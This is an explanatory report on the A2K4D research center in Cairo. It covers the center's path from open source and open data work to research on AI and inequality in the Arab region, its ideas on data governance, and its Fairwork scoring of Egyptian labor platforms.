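# The Access to Knowledge for Development Center (A2K4D) in Cairo and its research on AI

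## What is A2K4D, and how did it come to study AI?

The Access to Knowledge for Development Center (A2K4D) is a research center in the Onsi Sawiris School of Business at the American University in Cairo (AUC), a private university. The economist Nagla Rizk has directed it since its founding in 2010. Its staff study how digital technology, data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect development and inequality in Egypt, the rest of Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa (MENA).

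A2K4D says it aims to become a "knowledge hub" on technology and inclusive development, and to bring local issues into global debates. Its researchers think those debates draw too little on the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Much of the center's program now covers responsible AI and platform work. Responsible AI means building, using and governing AI according to principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and human oversight. The center runs a regional observatory on the subject, launched in February 2024 according to Open AIR's *MENA Observatory on Responsible AI*. Platform work is paid work that people find and manage through an app or website, such as driving, delivery, cleaning or tutoring. The center runs the Egyptian team of Fairwork, an international project that scores platforms on working conditions.

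The center first worked on copyright and software, then moved on to data and from there to AI. Most published accounts of this shift come from the center, its university, its partners or its funders. The center is small. A2K4D's *Team Bios* lists ten people, including several economists, an anthropologist and an urban planner. It lists no computer science degrees for any of them.

### The access-to-knowledge idea

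Rizk arrived at AUC as an economics undergraduate in 1979, according to the AUC School of Business. She earned a BA and an MA there and a PhD at McMaster University in Canada, and later chaired AUC's economics department and served as an associate dean, according to the American University in Cairo's *Nagla Rizk*. She studies the economics of knowledge, technology and development.

Knowledge is an unusual good in economics. A drug formula or a computer program can cost a great deal to develop but almost nothing to copy, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Who benefits therefore depends heavily on the rules about patents, copyright, licenses and secrecy. "Access to knowledge" is the position that wide access to information, technology and culture is a condition of human development, and that these rules should serve that end.

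The phrase also names a movement that formed in the early 2000s, partly around negotiations at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. Yale Law School's Information Society Project began a research program on the idea in 2004, and the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, later commissioned the project to study countries in the Global South. Rizk led the Egyptian team, which produced *Access to Knowledge in Egypt*, a book edited by Rizk and Shaver (2010) with chapters on medicines, music, software and government technology programs.

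In the book's foreword, the Yale law professor Jack Balkin sorts knowledge into four kinds: people's skills and education; information, including news, medical information, government information and data; goods with knowledge embedded in them, such as drugs and software; and tools for making more knowledge. He argues that policy should consider how widely all four spread as well as how much of each exists, and that people need the means to create and innovate as well as to consume.

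The list already included data in 2010. AI fits the scheme too, because a trained model is a product with knowledge embedded in it and a tool for producing more, is made from data, and takes skilled people to build. Someone who worried in 2010 about who controlled drug patents and software licenses would have much the same worry about who holds the data and the models.

One of Rizk's two chapters treats sharing in Egypt's music industry as a de facto commons, an alternative to copyright. The other, written with the AUC computer scientist Sherif El-Kassas, is about software. The software chapter opens with the claim, quoted in Global Voices' *Egypt* (2013), that two forces pull the digital economy in opposite directions, one multiplying small firms and the other enlarging big ones. The center has returned to that tension in nearly all its work since.

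### From open source software to open data

The center's earliest recorded events include a June 2010 meeting on open source research in the Arab world and a January 2011 lecture by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, both listed by the American University in Cairo. Anyone may read, change and pass on the code of free and open source software. *Free and open source software (FOSS) as a vehicle for human development* (Rizk, 2012) proposed that such software could help Egypt develop because it favors small businesses over large owners of proprietary code. Interviews with people in the field pointed to strong potential, above all for building skills, but interviews of this kind can only show what practitioners hope for, not whether open source raised anyone's income.

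Soon afterward, a team led by Rizk drafted Egypt's national strategy for open source software at the request of the Ministry of Communication and Information Technology, according to A2K4D's *Current and Previous Research*. The minister, Atef Helmy, announced that the ministry had adopted the strategy, as Farid reported in *Ministry of Communication adopts open source software strategy*.

It is less clear who wrote the strategy. In *Egypt Ministry of Information Adopts Open Source Strategy*, a short note from March 2014, the technology lawyer Heather Meeker says the ministry assigned the policy's development to a government body, the Software Engineering Competence Center. But Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt's ICT Ministry Starts Activating Free and Opens Source Software Strategy*, relaying a ministry statement, says that body was *activating* the strategy. Probably Rizk's team drafted it, the government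 body carried it out, and Meeker confused the two tasks. However, the claim that Rizk's team wrote it comes from A2K4D itself.

Meanwhile, the center continued its work on copyright, much of it through the Open African Innovation Research network (Open AIR), a group of universities in Africa and Canada that has the center as its North African hub. With Open AIR's support, the center did fieldwork on artistic expression in Egypt and Tunisia. It also joined a study of media ownership in 30 countries and co-edited a book on censorship. An old directory entry at CUIP Cairo describes the center as working on access to knowledge, intellectual property and human development. The center also belongs to a feminist AI network, and the later description it gave for the network's page, the A+ Alliance's *f<a+i>r Middle East and North Africa Hub*, lists AI first, followed by digital platforms, new forms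 of work and data governance.

Between those two descriptions, the center worked mostly on data. From 2015 to 2017 it led a project with Birzeit University in the West Bank and Al Akhawayn University in Morocco to improve how the region produces, manages and uses data. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, paid for Birzeit's part, according to Birzeit University's *Catalyzing the Creation of a Data Ecosystem*. In 2016 the center became the first MENA node of Open Data for Development (OD4D), a global network that promotes data anyone may use and republish.

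There was often little data to open in the MENA region. The regional chapter in *The State of Open Data* (2019) describes data scarcity as a substantial challenge there, because governments leave gaps in the data they collect, publish only part of it, and stop updating published series. The node's partners therefore often had to create data before they could share any. A2K4D's final report to IDRC, *Open Data for Development (OD4D) Node Middle East and North Africa (MENA)* (2018), describes the projects.

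One team mapped black carbon, a pollutant that harms the lungs, across Greater Cairo with a statistical model that estimates its level in each area from land use. A Tunisian partner used language-processing software to gauge the tone of coverage about gender in 22,200 news and social media items from Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. Researchers studying Cairo's Ring Road used mobile phones to photograph the unofficial stops where microbuses and three-wheeled tuk-tuks pick up passengers. Rizk later wrote about that study in Business Forward's *Covid-19 and the need for new approaches to capture informality in Egypt* (2020). The roads' safety scores ranged from 4.5 to 10. Most accessibility scores were around 4.5 out of 10, which fits with residents having made their own stops where the official system provided none.

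According to the report to IDRC, a planned project on farming data in Sudan collapsed because no organization there responded favorably. A Lebanese platform for cancer statistics went live, but its users could not get the raw data, even though it was part of an open data project. The node did show that small teams can produce usable data where the state publishes none. It is less clear whether this led any ministry to plan roads or clinics differently. Birzeit took over as regional hub in 2018.

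### What innovation indices miss

A second line of work, also within Open AIR, made the same complaint about missing information in the international rankings that governments use to judge how innovative their countries are. Rizk, El Said and colleagues (2018) argue in *Towards an Alternative Assessment of Innovation in Africa* that these rankings undercount innovation in African economies.

Their main example is the Global Innovation Index, which in its 2016 edition scored 128 economies on 82 indicators. The indicators feed seven pillars. Five cover inputs (institutions, human capital and research, infrastructure, and the sophistication of markets and of businesses), and two cover outputs (knowledge and technology, and creative work). The overall score is the average of the input average and the output average:

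Score = ½ × (mean of 5 input pillars) + ½ × (mean of 2 output pillars)

Each input pillar therefore carries a tenth of the score and each output pillar a quarter. One component, "innovation linkages", covers research ties between universities and industry, the state of business clusters, research money from abroad, joint ventures, and patents filed at three or more offices. A Cairo leather workshop that improves its tools with a neighbor's help and trains the neighbor's son adds nothing to any of these measures.

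There are a lot of such workshops. Informal workers, meaning those without a contract or social security, make up more than 60 percent of Egypt's labor force and produce 40 percent of its output, by the figures in Rizk's 2020 article. But the argument doesn't stop at the informal sector, since people in registered firms innovate informally too. Rizk, in a post for Open AIR, sets out four combinations:

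| | Formal sector | Informal sector |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal innovation** | A firm's research department | A formal collaboration between an informal business and a registered one |
| **Informal innovation** | Employees working together of their own accord | Users adapting a product for themselves |

Conventional measures capture the top left cell best. To cover the other cells, Rizk and colleagues propose studying collaboration, the ways people acquire skills (through apprenticeship and learning on the job as well as degrees), and the ways they protect or share what they know, including secrecy, customer loyalty and community sanctions against copying.

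The indices' bias toward formal innovation is hard to dispute, and others had already partly conceded it. Rizk and colleagues note that an annex to the Oslo Manual, the rich countries' standard guide to innovation surveys, states that small, incremental changes account for most innovation in developing countries. They also grant that a common measure is useful for comparing countries. Their claim that "most or all" of the sharing and skill-building they have in mind goes uncounted is only a hypothesis, and it needs to be tested with data.

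Some of the evidence came from a pilot survey that the center ran with Egypt's Academy of Scientific Research and Technology, covering 1,000 micro, small and medium firms in food and drink, leather, and textiles. In the preliminary results, firms built skills mostly by learning on the job, learning from one another and apprenticeship. University degrees and scholarships came last. That supports the point about skills, though one would expect apprenticeship to matter in these trades, and a survey of software firms might well give different results. The results also don't show how far Egypt would move in a ranking that counted apprentices.

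The center has since set up an Alternative Innovation Measurement Lab with money from AUC. The lab's stated aim is to "work towards" complementary measures, first in Egypt and later in other African countries. So far there is a well-argued critique and one survey, but no rival index.

### The turn to AI

By late 2017, A2K4D had spent two years studying missing data and about as long studying misleading metrics. The center says this work led it to AI, because AI systems learn from data. In its AI research, it concentrates on data as the major input and treats the arguments about AI and inequality as a continuation of older ones about computers, the internet and growth.

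A 2019 account by two of its researchers, El Houssamy and Weheba, of how the center came to study AI begins in November 2017, when Rizk and a colleague, Stefanie Felsberger, attended a symposium on AI and inclusion in Rio de Janeiro. Felsberger spoke there about the imbalance of power between those who use technology and those who produce it. In May 2018 Rizk spoke at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, using examples from the open data projects and the innovation metrics. She asked how AI could serve the whole world without being monopolized by the Global North or a powerful few.

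In September 2018, Nancy Salem, the coordinator of the center's data node, led a discussion of AI in the Global South at an open data conference in Buenos Aires. She described obstacles to AI in Africa, including infrastructure and access to technology and skills, and the risk that the continent would fall behind. Some participants thought that AI was decades from being fully realized anywhere and that Africa did not stand to suffer. Others feared that the Global South would be shut out of the debate.

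The center's work on AI then picked up pace. In October 2018 its annual workshop held a panel on the ethics and governance of AI. Staff reviewed the AI strategies of eight countries to see which would suit Egypt best. In early 2019 Rizk submitted a chapter on AI and inequality in the Middle East to an Oxford handbook, and that spring began teaching a graduate course with AI and data among its main themes. By 2020 Rizk was also on a technical committee for Egypt's national AI strategy, and was arguing that countries in the Global South often import AI models that don't fit local conditions. This was the earlier complaint about the innovation index, now applied to AI models. The older concern with data also remains. Rizk and Schonwetter (2024), in *Governance of Data and Data-driven Technology*, still approach AI through the rules for data and their effect on development.

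### Funders and partners

Outside money has paid for most of this, and one funder recurs.

| Funder | What it has supported |
|---|---|
| IDRC (Canada) | Open AIR's work, including the innovation metrics; the open data projects; the MENA Observatory on Responsible AI |
| Global Affairs Canada, the World Bank and the UK's former aid department | The OD4D network, which they created with IDRC |
| Ford Foundation (US) | Research on new forms of work and data in MENA |
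| MacArthur Foundation (US) | The 2010 book on Egypt |
| AUC | The innovation measurement lab |

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, has worked with A2K4D on projects about access to information in the solar energy sector and women who sell goods through social media. The academic partners contribute methods and connections. Yale's Information Society Project worked with A2K4D on books about access to knowledge, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center worked with it on a study of online debate and democratic transitions in the Arab world. The Oxford Internet Institute is A2K4D's partner in Fairwork. After seven years, A2K4D had 24 partners in 15 countries, according to the American University in Cairo.

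IDRC's funding is probably part of why the center turned to AI. The Canadian agency funded open data work in the region from 2015, and later funded work on responsible AI there with some of the same grantees. IDRC's *Governing responsible artificial intelligence and data* lists reports by Birzeit and the A2K4D team. Rizk's interest in who controls knowledge predates these grants and would very likely have led to AI research anyway. But the timing of that research, and its form as an observatory on *responsible* AI, may owe a good deal to what IDRC was willing to fund.

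## How does the center connect AI with inequality in the Arab region?

In a 2020 Oxford handbook chapter on AI and inequality in the Middle East, Rizk argues that governments and companies collect too little data about people who are already badly off. In her account, developers train AI systems on whatever data exist, and officials then make policy that overlooks the same people. She returns to this argument repeatedly in later papers and interviews.

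### From bad data to bad policy

The argument starts with inequality that existed before AI. Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Inequality in the Middle East* (2021), a summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes a region whose governments pursued technology and growth ahead of education, social services and political participation, and where the benefits did not trickle down. Many workers have low or middling skills, and the chapter treats their jobs as most at risk from automation. That view is dated, because graduates may now be as exposed as anyone. Language models translate and edit well, and as recently as 2024 Rizk and Schonwetter listed both as promising online work for educated people in poorer countries.

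In most of the region, the state holds the data through its statistical offices. In *Data for Development with Nagla Rizk*, an Instant Coffee podcast episode from the LSE Middle East Centre, Rizk cites a 2015 estimate that only 1.48 percent of data in the Arab world was open. About 71 percent of the government information in that survey was online in some form, but often in formats that software can't easily read or under legal restrictions. Until recently, Egypt's statistics agency published much of its data as PDFs. These barriers hurt small firms that might have built something with the data.

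The data also describe people inaccurately. Wright gives the example of remote villages with little internet access. Officials are unlikely to make much effort to reach them, so they probably collect data in better-connected places nearby and treat the results as typical of the whole area.

An AI system trained on such data reproduces the gaps, and its designers can add new ones. Rizk's examples are credit-scoring systems that consider an applicant's neighborhood, and ride-hailing systems that pay bonuses for long hours, which many women can't work. She expects the bias to grow as the systems keep learning. Finally, people missing from the data are left out of policy. Rizk and Schonwetter name informal workers, women and migrants as the groups most likely to be excluded this way from credit ratings and social protection.

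Rizk has four terms for these failures. She defines blindness and blur in the podcast, and lock in her paper with Schonwetter. This report takes its meaning of myopia from Wright's summary and from Rizk and Schonwetter's criticism of top-down methods.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data blindness | People don't appear in the data, so policymakers don't see them | Labor statistics that omit informal farm and domestic workers |
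| Data blur | Totals and averages hide differences between people | An employment figure that doesn't separate women from men |
| Data myopia | Statisticians take a narrow view from above and miss what happens on the ground | Judging an economy by its growth rate alone |
| Data lock | Governments or large companies keep data to themselves, or release them in a form others can't use | Statistics with undisclosed methods, or with a license requirement for reuse |

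Blindness, blur and myopia overlap, and Wright's summary doesn't clearly distinguish them. Lock is a separate problem, because a government can lock up excellent data.

Rizk's most detailed example is a grant of 500 Egyptian pounds that the state offered informal workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. To qualify, a woman who sewed at home for her neighbors, for example, needed an identity card that listed irregular work. A card that listed no work ruled her out. The government announced the application online, so she had to be able to read and have internet access. The form offered job categories such as carpenter and welder, which in Egypt are men's trades. She then had to collect the money with a smart card at a cash machine. By Rizk's figures, the state identified 2.5 million eligible workers, an eighth of the roughly 20 million people who work informally.

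As Rizk says, this case involved no AI, but it shows how an entry in a record can determine who gets help. Better statistics would have solved only part of the problem, since the online form and the cash machine would have stopped a woman who can't read even if the state had counted her. The argument that bad data leads to harm by AI also still rests mostly on reasoning. The credit and ride-hailing examples are types of system found in many countries, and Rizk gives no measurements of their effects in Egypt.

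### Three tensions and an argument about them

Bad data result partly from political choices. In *Beyond Robots*, a conversation published by Brandeis University, Rizk and Shah (2024) discuss AI in Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and Rizk names three tensions that she thinks will shape AI's future in the region.

The center connects AI with inequality through three ideas. The first is that technology can widen inequality or narrow it. The second is that Arab governments have historically favored economic freedoms over civil liberties, and big technology companies over small businesses. Rizk and Schonwetter give an example from 2019, when Egypt regulated ride-hailing apps and set fees that small local firms couldn't afford. The third is what Rizk calls technological determinism, the habit of investing in technology and expecting benefits to follow without the laws, business conditions and skills that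 would make it useful.

Rizk's main evidence is Egypt before the 2011 uprising. The government built a strong telecommunications network in the 1990s to drive growth, which at times reached 7 percent a year. But inequality remained extreme, and in January 2011 people revolted. This shows that growth figures were a poor guide to how Egyptians were living, though it doesn't prove that the investment caused the inequality or that inequality alone caused the revolt. The network also supports Rizk's point that technology can do both good and harm. *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek et al., 2021), a report that Rizk co-wrote, describes how activists organized on an internet that the state had introduced for business.

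Rizk is still optimistic. She points to the region's many young graduates, the growth of startups since 2011 and a few sympathetic policymakers, and expects "small wins". Her optimism depends on governments steering AI toward inclusion and on rich Arab countries working with poor ones instead of competing. She concedes that political will has so far mostly benefited large businesses that cooperate with the state.

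Omer Shah, an anthropologist who lived between Jeddah and Mecca from 2017 to 2019, is more pessimistic. Startups in Mecca use computer vision to spot dangerous crowding among pilgrims, and robots hand out holy water and answer questions about ritual. Shah worries that this way of thinking reduces every problem to technical adjustments, so that nobody looks for a lasting political or social solution. It also hides the labor that the systems depend on. The new navigation and crowd systems rely on the knowledge of Mecca's traditional pilgrim guides, yet diminish the guides' work.

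Rizk and Shah agree on much about the present, but they disagree about whether governments can use AI for social ends or whether adopting it makes them less likely to pursue those ends. Shah's evidence comes from one unusual city in a very rich state, and overcrowding at a pilgrimage is at least partly a technical problem. Rizk's optimism depends on governments doing several things that, by her own account, they have mostly not done, so I read her argument more as a list of demands than a forecast.

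### Rich states and poor ones

Rizk acknowledges that the region includes countries as different as the United Arab Emirates, which has a minister for AI, and Mauritania, which can afford very little. But the account of missing data fits Egypt better than it fits the Gulf. Saudi Arabia, for example, films and tracks pilgrims, so it has plenty of data about them. The people most at risk in the Gulf may be visible to the state but have little power over it. Better labor statistics would not protect the immigrant taxi drivers in Dubai whose jobs are threatened by driverless cars, an example the anthropologist Yasmine Moataz gave at a workshop in Cairo in 2019.

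The gap between countries also has causes other than data. In *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Arafeh (2025) argues that uneven investment in AI will widen inequality within the region. The Economic Research Forum's *The risks of a two-speed AI economy in MENA* warns of a similar split in jobs, with well-prepared countries moving ahead and the rest struggling to keep up. Money and technology don't guarantee inclusion. Another Economic Research Forum column, on digital government, describes the Gulf states as having a technological advantage but limited inclusiveness, and Egypt as having broad reach but responding little to feedback.

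Emigration of skilled workers is one way the gap can widen. In the figures Rizk gave in 2024, unemployment in Egypt was 22 percent among people with advanced education. Yet AI companies there told the center's researchers that they had trouble keeping staff, who leave for the Global North or the Gulf. Rizk would like the region's countries to treat their differences as complementary, with some supplying skills and others capital. In a sense this is already happening, but the Gulf gets much of the benefit from workers Egypt paid to educate. Cooperation would need to include some return for the countries that workers leave.

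### When it is better to be missing

The economist Catherine Tucker has made an argument about the United States that is much like Rizk's. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025), she proposes that regulators treat missing data as a harm equal in importance to bias. She uses "algorithmic exclusion" to mean failure or harm that arises because a system has too little input data about someone.

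The definition separates two stages that Rizk tends to treat as one. Developers first train a model on data about many people. Later, someone gives the model data about one person to get a prediction. Most work on fairness deals with the training stage, but a model trained on perfectly representative data still can't assess a person who has no record. Tucker compares this to a GPS device in a tunnel, which may have an excellent map but can't locate the car.

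A lender's model that needs five years of formal income history will return no prediction for an informal worker. An audit that compares approval rates won't catch this, because the worker never gets a decision. Statisticians can often estimate missing data from similar people, but Tucker and colleagues found that many real systems, including some at companies close to credit bureaus, return no prediction instead.

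This supports Rizk's claim that absence from data does harm, and it clarifies the remedy. The Egyptian seamstress needs to appear in national surveys so that policymakers know about people like her. To get a loan, she also needs a record of her own that a lender can use.

However, some AI systems do not depend on such records. *Seeing the Unseen* (Tucker and Clement, 2025), a chapter on the Asia-Pacific region for the UN Development Programme, discusses devices that photograph the eye and detect damage from diabetes within a minute. The patient needs no existing records, because the device creates the data on the spot. Gaps in the training data can still matter, since developers trained two such devices on people from Britain, the United States and Singapore.

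Tucker also names two situations in which being missing from the data may be better. One is when a system exists to find people and take something away from them, like the systems American immigration authorities use. The other is when people stay out of the data on purpose.

In Egypt, the center works with women who sell goods informally through Facebook and WhatsApp. Rizk says they fear the state will tax them if it learns about their businesses, so the center seeks tax breaks for them. Being visible to the state also carries more serious dangers than tax. Rizk and Schonwetter report that fewer than half of Arab countries had data protection laws in 2024, while national security agencies held personal data from digital identity programs. They also warn that facial recognition can be used for political surveillance. Rizk's slogan that invisibility in data means invisibility in policy is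 true when a government wants to help. People who have reason to fear their government need legal protection before anyone makes them more visible.

### Who imagines the machines

Rizk is also concerned about who is missing from discussions of what AI is for. On October 13, 2019, the center and Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held a workshop in Cairo on how people in the region imagine intelligent machines. It was part of a worldwide series, with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind's ethics unit. Artists, novelists, journalists, engineers and academics spoke on four panels, and the organizers combined the discussion with a literature review in their 2021 report.

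Dihal and colleagues' main finding is that Western ideas of progress strongly shape the region's hopes for technology. They write that many people in the region have come to accept an image of the Middle East as a "technology desert" with no resources or ideas of its own. But three brothers in medieval Baghdad described how to build nearly a hundred automata, and *The Thousand and One Nights* has a brass horseman that directs travelers. The report contrasts local startups, which it treats as expressing local hopes, with government programs that often follow Western models.

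Islam hardly came up at the workshop, where speakers were much more worried that AI would deepen inequality. Robots in the region's popular culture are often female servants, such as Ruby in an Egyptian comedy sketch of the 1980s, whereas a robot modeled on the philosopher Ibn Sina and an Egyptian bank's chatbot are male.

These findings are suggestive, but the evidence is thin. Five of the fifteen panelists came from the two organizing centers, and the project didn't survey the public. A handful of robots and chatbots can't establish a regional pattern, and one of the report's examples, a virtual assistant called Elves, is gender-neutral. A small group of specialists seldom mentioned Islam, but that is weak evidence of how most Muslims in the region think about AI. The contrast between startups and governments is also too simple. Halan, which the report praises, adapted ride-hailing to Egypt's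 tuk-tuks, so it is both a local solution and a variation on an American business.

The workshop brought out disagreement within the center. Farah Ghazal, then a researcher there, questioned the familiar choice between AI for good and AI for ill. She wanted to know first who in the Global South has the power to create and use AI, which is closer to Shah's position than to Rizk's.

### Three hopeful futures

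Rizk took a more practical approach in *Artificial Intelligence Futures for the Arab Region* (2025), which she wrote with four others for the UN's Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA). The team interviewed nine experts and set out three pathways that Arab countries might follow or combine over the next 10 to 20 years.

- **Partnership:** Countries adapt AI from abroad to their own priorities, using foreign partners, open source software and experts who have emigrated. The team thinks this may suit some countries better than building everything at home.
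- **Identity:** Countries invest in AI that works in Arabic and its dialects, and use AI to restore damaged art, translate old texts and recreate lost historical sites.
- **Development:** Countries direct AI at the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The world is behind on 80 percent of the 169 targets.

All three depend on training people and building institutions, which is how Rizk answers technological determinism. The Arabic models would also address one kind of missing data, because systems built mainly on English text can fail on Arabic.

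But all three pathways are strategies with good outcomes. None describes a future in which a few companies own the useful data, or the Gulf pulls further ahead while Egypt loses its engineers. A government therefore can't use the report to judge how likely such futures are, or which pathway would best prevent them. The partnership pathway could also lead to a problem that Rizk had already described with Schonwetter, in which poorer countries supply raw data to foreign companies and then pay for the products made from it.

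### What the Global South asks of AI governance

That fear of dependence shapes the center's view of AI governance. Rizk and Schonwetter examine six problems in regulating data and the technology built on it, and choose three as the most urgent: the concentration of data in large companies, the treatment of platform workers, and intellectual property, including who owns data. Biased and inaccurate AI is one of the other three. They are most concerned with who owns the inputs and who keeps the profits. These questions also affect the people who label data and moderate content for AI and social media companies, many of them in the Global South. Rizk contributed a comment to a Global Fairness Initiative report that found widespread violations of these workers' labor rights.

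Rizk and Schonwetter do not discuss catastrophic risk or loss of human control over AI, and the Cambridge report mentions robot revolts and superintelligence only as themes in stories and public debate.

Rizk and Schonwetter's proposals follow from these priorities. Poorer countries should have a stronger voice where international rules are made. Competition authorities should ensure that small firms can get essential market data, and governments should open their own data. People affected by an algorithm should be represented in its design. Since no single country can control a global platform, neighboring countries should align their laws. They don't favor keeping all data within national borders, however, as they accept the UN trade body's warning that tight limits on data flows can deprive a poor country of investment and access to useful services.

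Giving poorer countries more influence usually means giving it to their governments, and the second tension Rizk identifies is that Arab governments tend to favor big firms over citizens. She and Schonwetter want communities and civil society to shape the rules, but it is hard to see what would make a reluctant government listen to them. Egypt did not consult civil society on the draft of its first data protection law, passed in 2020, and it exempted the central bank from the law.

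## What has the center found about platform work in Egypt?

For many Egyptians, a ride-hailing or delivery app was probably the first automated system with direct power over their income. Algorithms on these apps assign jobs, monitor performance, impose penalties and suspend accounts, while the companies say the workers are not their employees, according to *Modern Work Patterns in the New Labor Law* by Masaar, an Egyptian group of lawyers and technologists that promotes digital rights. Small details of the software can cost workers money. The Saudi delivery platform Mrsool removed a three-second wait from its app after couriers complained that it was losing them orders, Fairwork reported in its first Egyptian ratings.

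Rizk published a study of Uber drivers in Egypt in 2017, and the center's researchers have since scored platforms for Fairwork in two rounds, 2021 and 2022/23. They see platforms as a source of both badly needed work and risk, which makes sense given the other jobs available. According to Fairwork's second report, most Egyptian workers are informal, and about 40 percent of those work inside the formal sector. Even in registered private firms, only 31 percent of workers have a contract and 34 percent have social insurance.

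Nobody knows how many Egyptians work through platforms, a problem Rizk calls data blindness. The 2021 report gives an estimate of 100,000 to 200,000, about 90 percent of them Uber drivers, yet Mrsool alone had 130,000 registered couriers. Many of those couriers may have been inactive, but the figures are hard to reconcile and there are no official ones.

### How Fairwork scores a platform

The Cairo team starts with desk research on each platform's contracts, policies and app. It asks managers for interviews and documents, and interviews six to ten workers per platform. The team then proposes a score, and Fairwork researchers from other countries and the central office score the same evidence separately. The platform can submit more evidence before publication.

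Each of Fairwork's five principles is worth a basic point and an advanced point, and a platform can't earn the advanced point without the basic one. The team gives a point only on clear evidence, so a low score may mean that conditions are bad or that the company didn't supply proof. The 2022/23 scores of Orcas, an Egyptian tutoring platform, and Talabat, a delivery platform from the Gulf, show how the points add up.

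| Principle | Basic point | Advanced point | Orcas | Talabat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the minimum wage, after costs | At least a living wage, after costs | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | Protection from the job's particular risks | Sick pay and a safety net | 1 | 1 |
| Contracts | Clear terms under local law, and a data policy | No unfair terms | 1 | 0 |
| Management | A human contact and a way to appeal | Action against discrimination, including by algorithms | 1 | 2 |
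| Representation | A safe way for workers to speak collectively | A recognized union or a role in governance | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **6** | **4** |

Orcas sets minimum hourly rates above the living wage, pays tutors for canceled sessions, and runs a Facebook group where they can raise complaints and hold votes. It has an anti-discrimination policy but couldn't show that it did anything more to include disadvantaged groups. Talabat did show this, through an agreement with the UN refugee agency to make it easier for refugees to join. It also gave couriers safety gear and a way to appeal, but earned no points for its contracts or representation.

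The advanced management point matters most for research on AI because it requires a platform to show that any algorithm deciding who gets work, or what they earn, is transparent and doesn't disadvantage groups such as women. Four platforms earned the point in 2022/23. The evidence published for them consists of anti-discrimination statements, recruitment posts, publicity campaigns and Talabat's refugee agreement, none of which concerns an algorithm.

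Mona, a cleaner on a home-services platform, told researchers that she avoided complaining because she had received fewer jobs after complaining in the past. Her colleague Nada said the platform had deactivated her for refusing orders during her university exams. These accounts don't show whether software or a manager made the decisions, and the workers may not know.

### The two rounds

In 2021 the team scored seven platforms. Fairwork's online summary gives the range of scores as 0 to 5, but the lowest score it lists is 1. In 2022/23 the team scored ten platforms, with scores ranging from 0 to 6.

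| Platform | Service | 2021 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orcas | Tutoring | 4 | 6 |
| Mrsool | Delivery | 4 | 6 |
| Breadfast | Grocery delivery | – | 6 |
| Filkhedma | Home services | 5 | 5 |
| Talabat | Delivery | 1 | 4 |
| Uber | Ride-hailing | 1 | 3 |
| Swvl | Bus booking | 3 | 1 |
| Elmenus | Food delivery | – | 1 |
| Taskty | Home services | – | 1 |
| inDrive | Ride-hailing | – | 0 |
| Mongez | Delivery | 1 | – |

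The six platforms rated in both rounds averaged 3 points in 2021 and just over 4 in 2022/23. The marking may have become stricter. In 2021 Mrsool earned both representation points, partly for declaring that it would negotiate with a couriers' union. In the later round no platform earned the advanced representation point, and the team cited Egypt's legal restrictions on unions.

Fairwork has not carried out a later Egyptian round, although it has continued to publish ratings for other countries. In August 2026, its Egypt page still gave the 2022/23 scores as the latest. The scores are a useful record of that period but a poor guide to which app treats its workers best today.

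### Pay

In 2022/23, eight of the ten platforms could show that workers earned at least the minimum wage of 2,400 Egyptian pounds a month (about $80) after accounting for factors such as fuel costs and unpaid waiting. In 2021, when the minimum was 2,000 pounds, only three of seven could. But the 2,400-pound minimum was less than half the estimated living wage of 5,045 pounds, which only Orcas met. That helps explain why 12,000 Talabat riders held a two-day strike for higher wages in April 2022, although Fairwork gave Talabat its point for basic pay.

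Annual inflation rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 24.4 percent in December 2022, which made the comparison worse. The living wage figure dates from April 2022, and the team acknowledges that devaluation would have raised it sharply since then.

The pay points are also based on hourly earnings during active hours, which may not add up to a living. Orcas expects as little as six hours a week from its tutors, which would bring in about 158 pounds at the living wage rate of 26.3 pounds an hour. In 2021 Filkhedma's cleaners earned around 61 pounds an hour after costs, when the minimum was 12.5, yet the team withheld the living wage point and noted that the cleaners could go long periods without orders. It is hard to see why idle time should count against Filkhedma and not against Orcas.

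Unlike most of the other platforms, Breadfast gave its roughly 1,000 riders employment contracts, a base salary of 3,500 pounds, health insurance and sick pay. It was the only platform to earn both points for conditions. This suggests that a delivery company in Cairo can employ its couriers, at least while investors or customers will pay for it. However, one rider said the 20-minute delivery target made journeys dangerous. Breadfast also paid riders extra for each delivery, and the advanced conditions point requires that pay not encourage excessive risk.

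### What platforms changed

The team credits its talks with platforms for ten changes in the second round, up from three in the first. Mrsool put its terms under Egyptian law instead of Saudi law and added an anti-discrimination policy. Breadfast adopted anti-discrimination and data protection policies and told riders how to reach the staff who handle safety problems. Filkhedma began inviting people with disabilities to apply. Orcas reworded its data terms, added a way for tutors to report problems with clients, made a tutor a moderator of the Facebook group, and said it would recognize an independent body of tutors.

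Some of these changes could matter a good deal, since a courier in Cairo has little use for a contract under Saudi law. But none of the ten changes raised anyone's pay, and several were only new wording. Breadfast gained two of its six points from policies it added after consulting the team that was scoring it. Six to ten interviews are unlikely to show whether the company has since punished a manager for discrimination.

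In response to the complaint about small samples, Fairwork says its interviews are meant to show how the work is done and to check that a platform's policies exist in practice, not to be representative. That is a reasonable defense when the question is whether riders get helmets, but a weaker one for pay, which varies from worker to worker, or for discrimination, which may affect only a few.

Recruitment may also have skewed the samples towards people who were short of money or knew one another, because the team found some workers through earlier interviewees and paid them in supermarket vouchers, with more for referrals. The second report states that all interviews were in English, which would have excluded most Egyptian couriers and cleaners. That statement is probably a copying mistake, since the same report describes adapting the principles to "the UK context", and the 2021 interviews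 were in Arabic.

Four platforms improved their scores, but the team's influence is also hard to separate from other causes. The team attributes the gains of Mrsool and Talabat largely to "Your Road is Safe", a Ministry of Social Solidarity initiative that offered couriers social insurance, safety gear and training. Uber gained two points but does not appear on the list of changes. Orcas is therefore the clearest case of a platform whose score rose because of the team's advice.

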